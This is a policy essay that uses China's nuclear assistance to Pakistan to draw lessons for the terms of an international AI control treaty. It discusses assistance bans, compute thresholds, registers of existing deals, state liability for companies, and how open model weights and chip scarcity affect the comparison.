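The AI cooperation that China and Pakistan have announced is civilian. Radio Pakistan's *Pakistan signs WAICO agreement in China* (2026) reports that Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. *Pakistan China discuss AI, trade in Shanghai* (Hussain, 2026) counts 29 signatories, including China, Russia and Indonesia. Pakistan's Foreign Office said it hoped the organisation would promote "equitable access to AI", which is almost the opposite of what a control agreement aims to do. The next day Dar discussed AI and trade with China's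 foreign minister, Wang Yi.

Smaller deals have been similar. That month Pakistan's Higher Education Commission signed agreements in Beijing that should bring AI-equipped classrooms to Pakistan, according to China Economic Net's *HEC Seals Twin Beijing Agreements to Bring Chinese Vocational Expertise* (2026). In August the agriculture minister of Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province, went to a trade fair in Guiyang to find Chinese partners who could supply AI tools to small farmers (*AI cooperation with China brings hope to Pakistan's small farmers*, 2026). American analysts worried in the 1980s that civilian nuclear projects could hide secret help. Nothing in these AI deals suggests that they do, though public announcements would be very unlikely to reveal it.

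### Treaty terms that the Pakistani case suggests

China reportedly supplied the uranium and the weapon drawings, its most dangerous assistance, before it had accepted any nuclear rules, so even perfect treaty wording would not have stopped it. An AI treaty would likewise come too late for model weights that a client already had. Better wording could still have made China's transfers after 1992 harder to defend, and it could do the same for a patron's transfers of AI.

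One such term is a duty not to assist that defines assistance. The NPT does not define it, so Chinese officials could call the magnets peaceful cooperation. The AI draft is clearer because it lists the kinds of help with research that it forbids, and these would plainly include the sort of coaching that Pakistani scientists reportedly received. Negotiators could extend the list to giving away weights and lending chips. They would also need to keep a general ban, because a state could otherwise argue that anything not on the list is legal.

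A lawful AI service can also help a client's armed forces, so an unlimited ban on assistance would cover almost every sale of software. The duty would need a threshold, such as a model's training computation or its score on tests of dangerous skills. Training computation is easier to check, but a fixed limit would allow more capable models each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level every year, so a model trained within the limit three years from now could match one that needs 27 times as much computation today. Their draft would let the technical staff adjust the thresholds, but any change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

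The second lesson concerns existing deals. China could claim that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) exemption for such deals covered Chashma 3 and 4, because the exemption was vague and China's 2004 declaration was not public. A closed public list naming Chashma 1 and 2 would have left little room for that claim. An AI treaty could require every new member to list each foreign data centre it has promised, with the number of chips and a final delivery date, and treat anything unlisted as a new deal. The register in the draft already covers the location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers of chips in large clusters, but only on members' own territory.

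The American remote-access rule treats existing arrangements differently. Data centres that were already giving Chinese companies significant computing power have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster considers some of the government's claims about earlier deployments contestable, but a deadline forces an early end to the dispute, whereas the NSG has been arguing about Chashma since 2010.

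A closed list has a drawback. China wanted to keep its Pakistani business, so if NSG members had insisted on a closed list, it might have stayed out of the group or joined with a longer list. Either way, the other members would at least have known what they were accepting.

The magnet sale suggests a third term, which would make states answerable for their companies. China escaped sanctions because Washington could not prove that Chinese leaders knew about the sale. A treaty could remove that defence by treating a state firm's exports as the state's own. This would be too narrow for AI, since private companies own most of the important chips and models. The draft's rule for training is broader and forbids a member to permit a banned run by "any entity within its jurisdiction". Negotiators could apply the same wording to exports.

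Liability works only if governments are willing to impose the penalty. The main sanction in the magnet case would have badly hurt American exporters, which gave the US government strong reason to avoid it. The draft allows a range of responses, starting with extra monitoring and the surrender of hardware. A treaty would also be harder to bargain away than a national rule. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to affiliates of the companies on its lists. Within weeks it agreed to suspend the change for a year, and China suspended new controls on rare earths in return, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

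The hardest term to obtain would be one that leaves findings of fact to people with no stake in the outcome. American officials who judged China's conduct also had aircraft and reactors to sell. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could not rule against China without China's consent. The draft AI agreement has the same problem, because only its Executive Council can find a violation, and the council decides by consensus. China could block a finding about its help to Pakistan, and the United States could do the same for its own allies. The council must also agree before inspectors can make a surprise visit to a suspected site.

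The draft is stronger where it requires agreement in advance. A member needs its rival's approval to start a large training run or export chipmaking equipment, so the rival can block either one with a veto. If the council instead has to find a violation, the member has already acted and a veto protects it. A patron could still avoid asking for approval, as China did over its reactors, by declaring a training run too small to need it. Someone independent would then have to decide whether that was true.

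One solution would be to let the coalition's technical staff publish their measurements and allow council members to veto only the penalty. The staff would need more independence than the draft gives them, since the council appoints and can dismiss their director. Great powers would dislike this, but publicity has worked before. Algeria promised to accept inspections soon after press leaks exposed its Chinese reactor in 1991.

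Scher and colleagues offer a much more forceful way round a veto. A member with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions", from cyberattacks to military strikes, which the council would review afterwards. Using force against a client could start a war with its patron. The threat could also backfire, since fear of an air raid on Kahuta reportedly led General Zia to ask China for weapon-grade uranium.

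### Reasons to doubt the comparison

A client may not need a patron, because it can download published model weights. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and companies had released many of them openly. Pakistan, by contrast, could never have downloaded a tested warhead design. If the best published models are good enough for a client's purposes, controlling gifts between governments will achieve little.

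India can download the same published model weights as Pakistan, so open publication makes everyone more capable without giving a client a lead over its enemy. China's help with the bomb was valuable to Pakistan because China did not offer it to India. A patron seeking to give its client an advantage would have to supply something private, such as an unreleased model, a secret training method or more computing power. Published weights therefore weaken the case for controlling ordinary models much more than the case for controlling the most advanced ones.

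A shortage of chips would probably keep a patron from making its client an equal, but not from helping it past the draft treaty's thresholds. China could easily spare the uranium it gave Pakistan, whereas AI companies want all the chips they can get, and China in particular has trouble buying the best ones. Large gifts would therefore be hard to spare. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 100,000 H100s for about 12 days, even on the draft's generous assumptions about efficiency. Scarcity would hardly limit a gift of 758 chips, which is less than 1% of such a cluster.

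A patron might also withhold AI from a client because it fears the consequences. Khan's sale of the Chinese design showed that a client can pass on what it receives, and stolen or resold weights could reach the patron's enemies within hours. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if any state loses control of a sufficiently powerful AI, all states are in danger, including the one that supplied it. A Pakistani bomb, by contrast, posed little threat to China. A patron that accepted their argument would have a strong reason of its own to keep its most capable systems at home.

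That belief may be the best protection available, but leaders would have to hold it firmly during a rivalry. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect that some governments would risk losing control if the alternative were falling behind. Such a patron could still try to limit the danger by giving the client remote access instead of the model weights. The client would then have nothing to copy, and the patron could convince itself that it had kept control.
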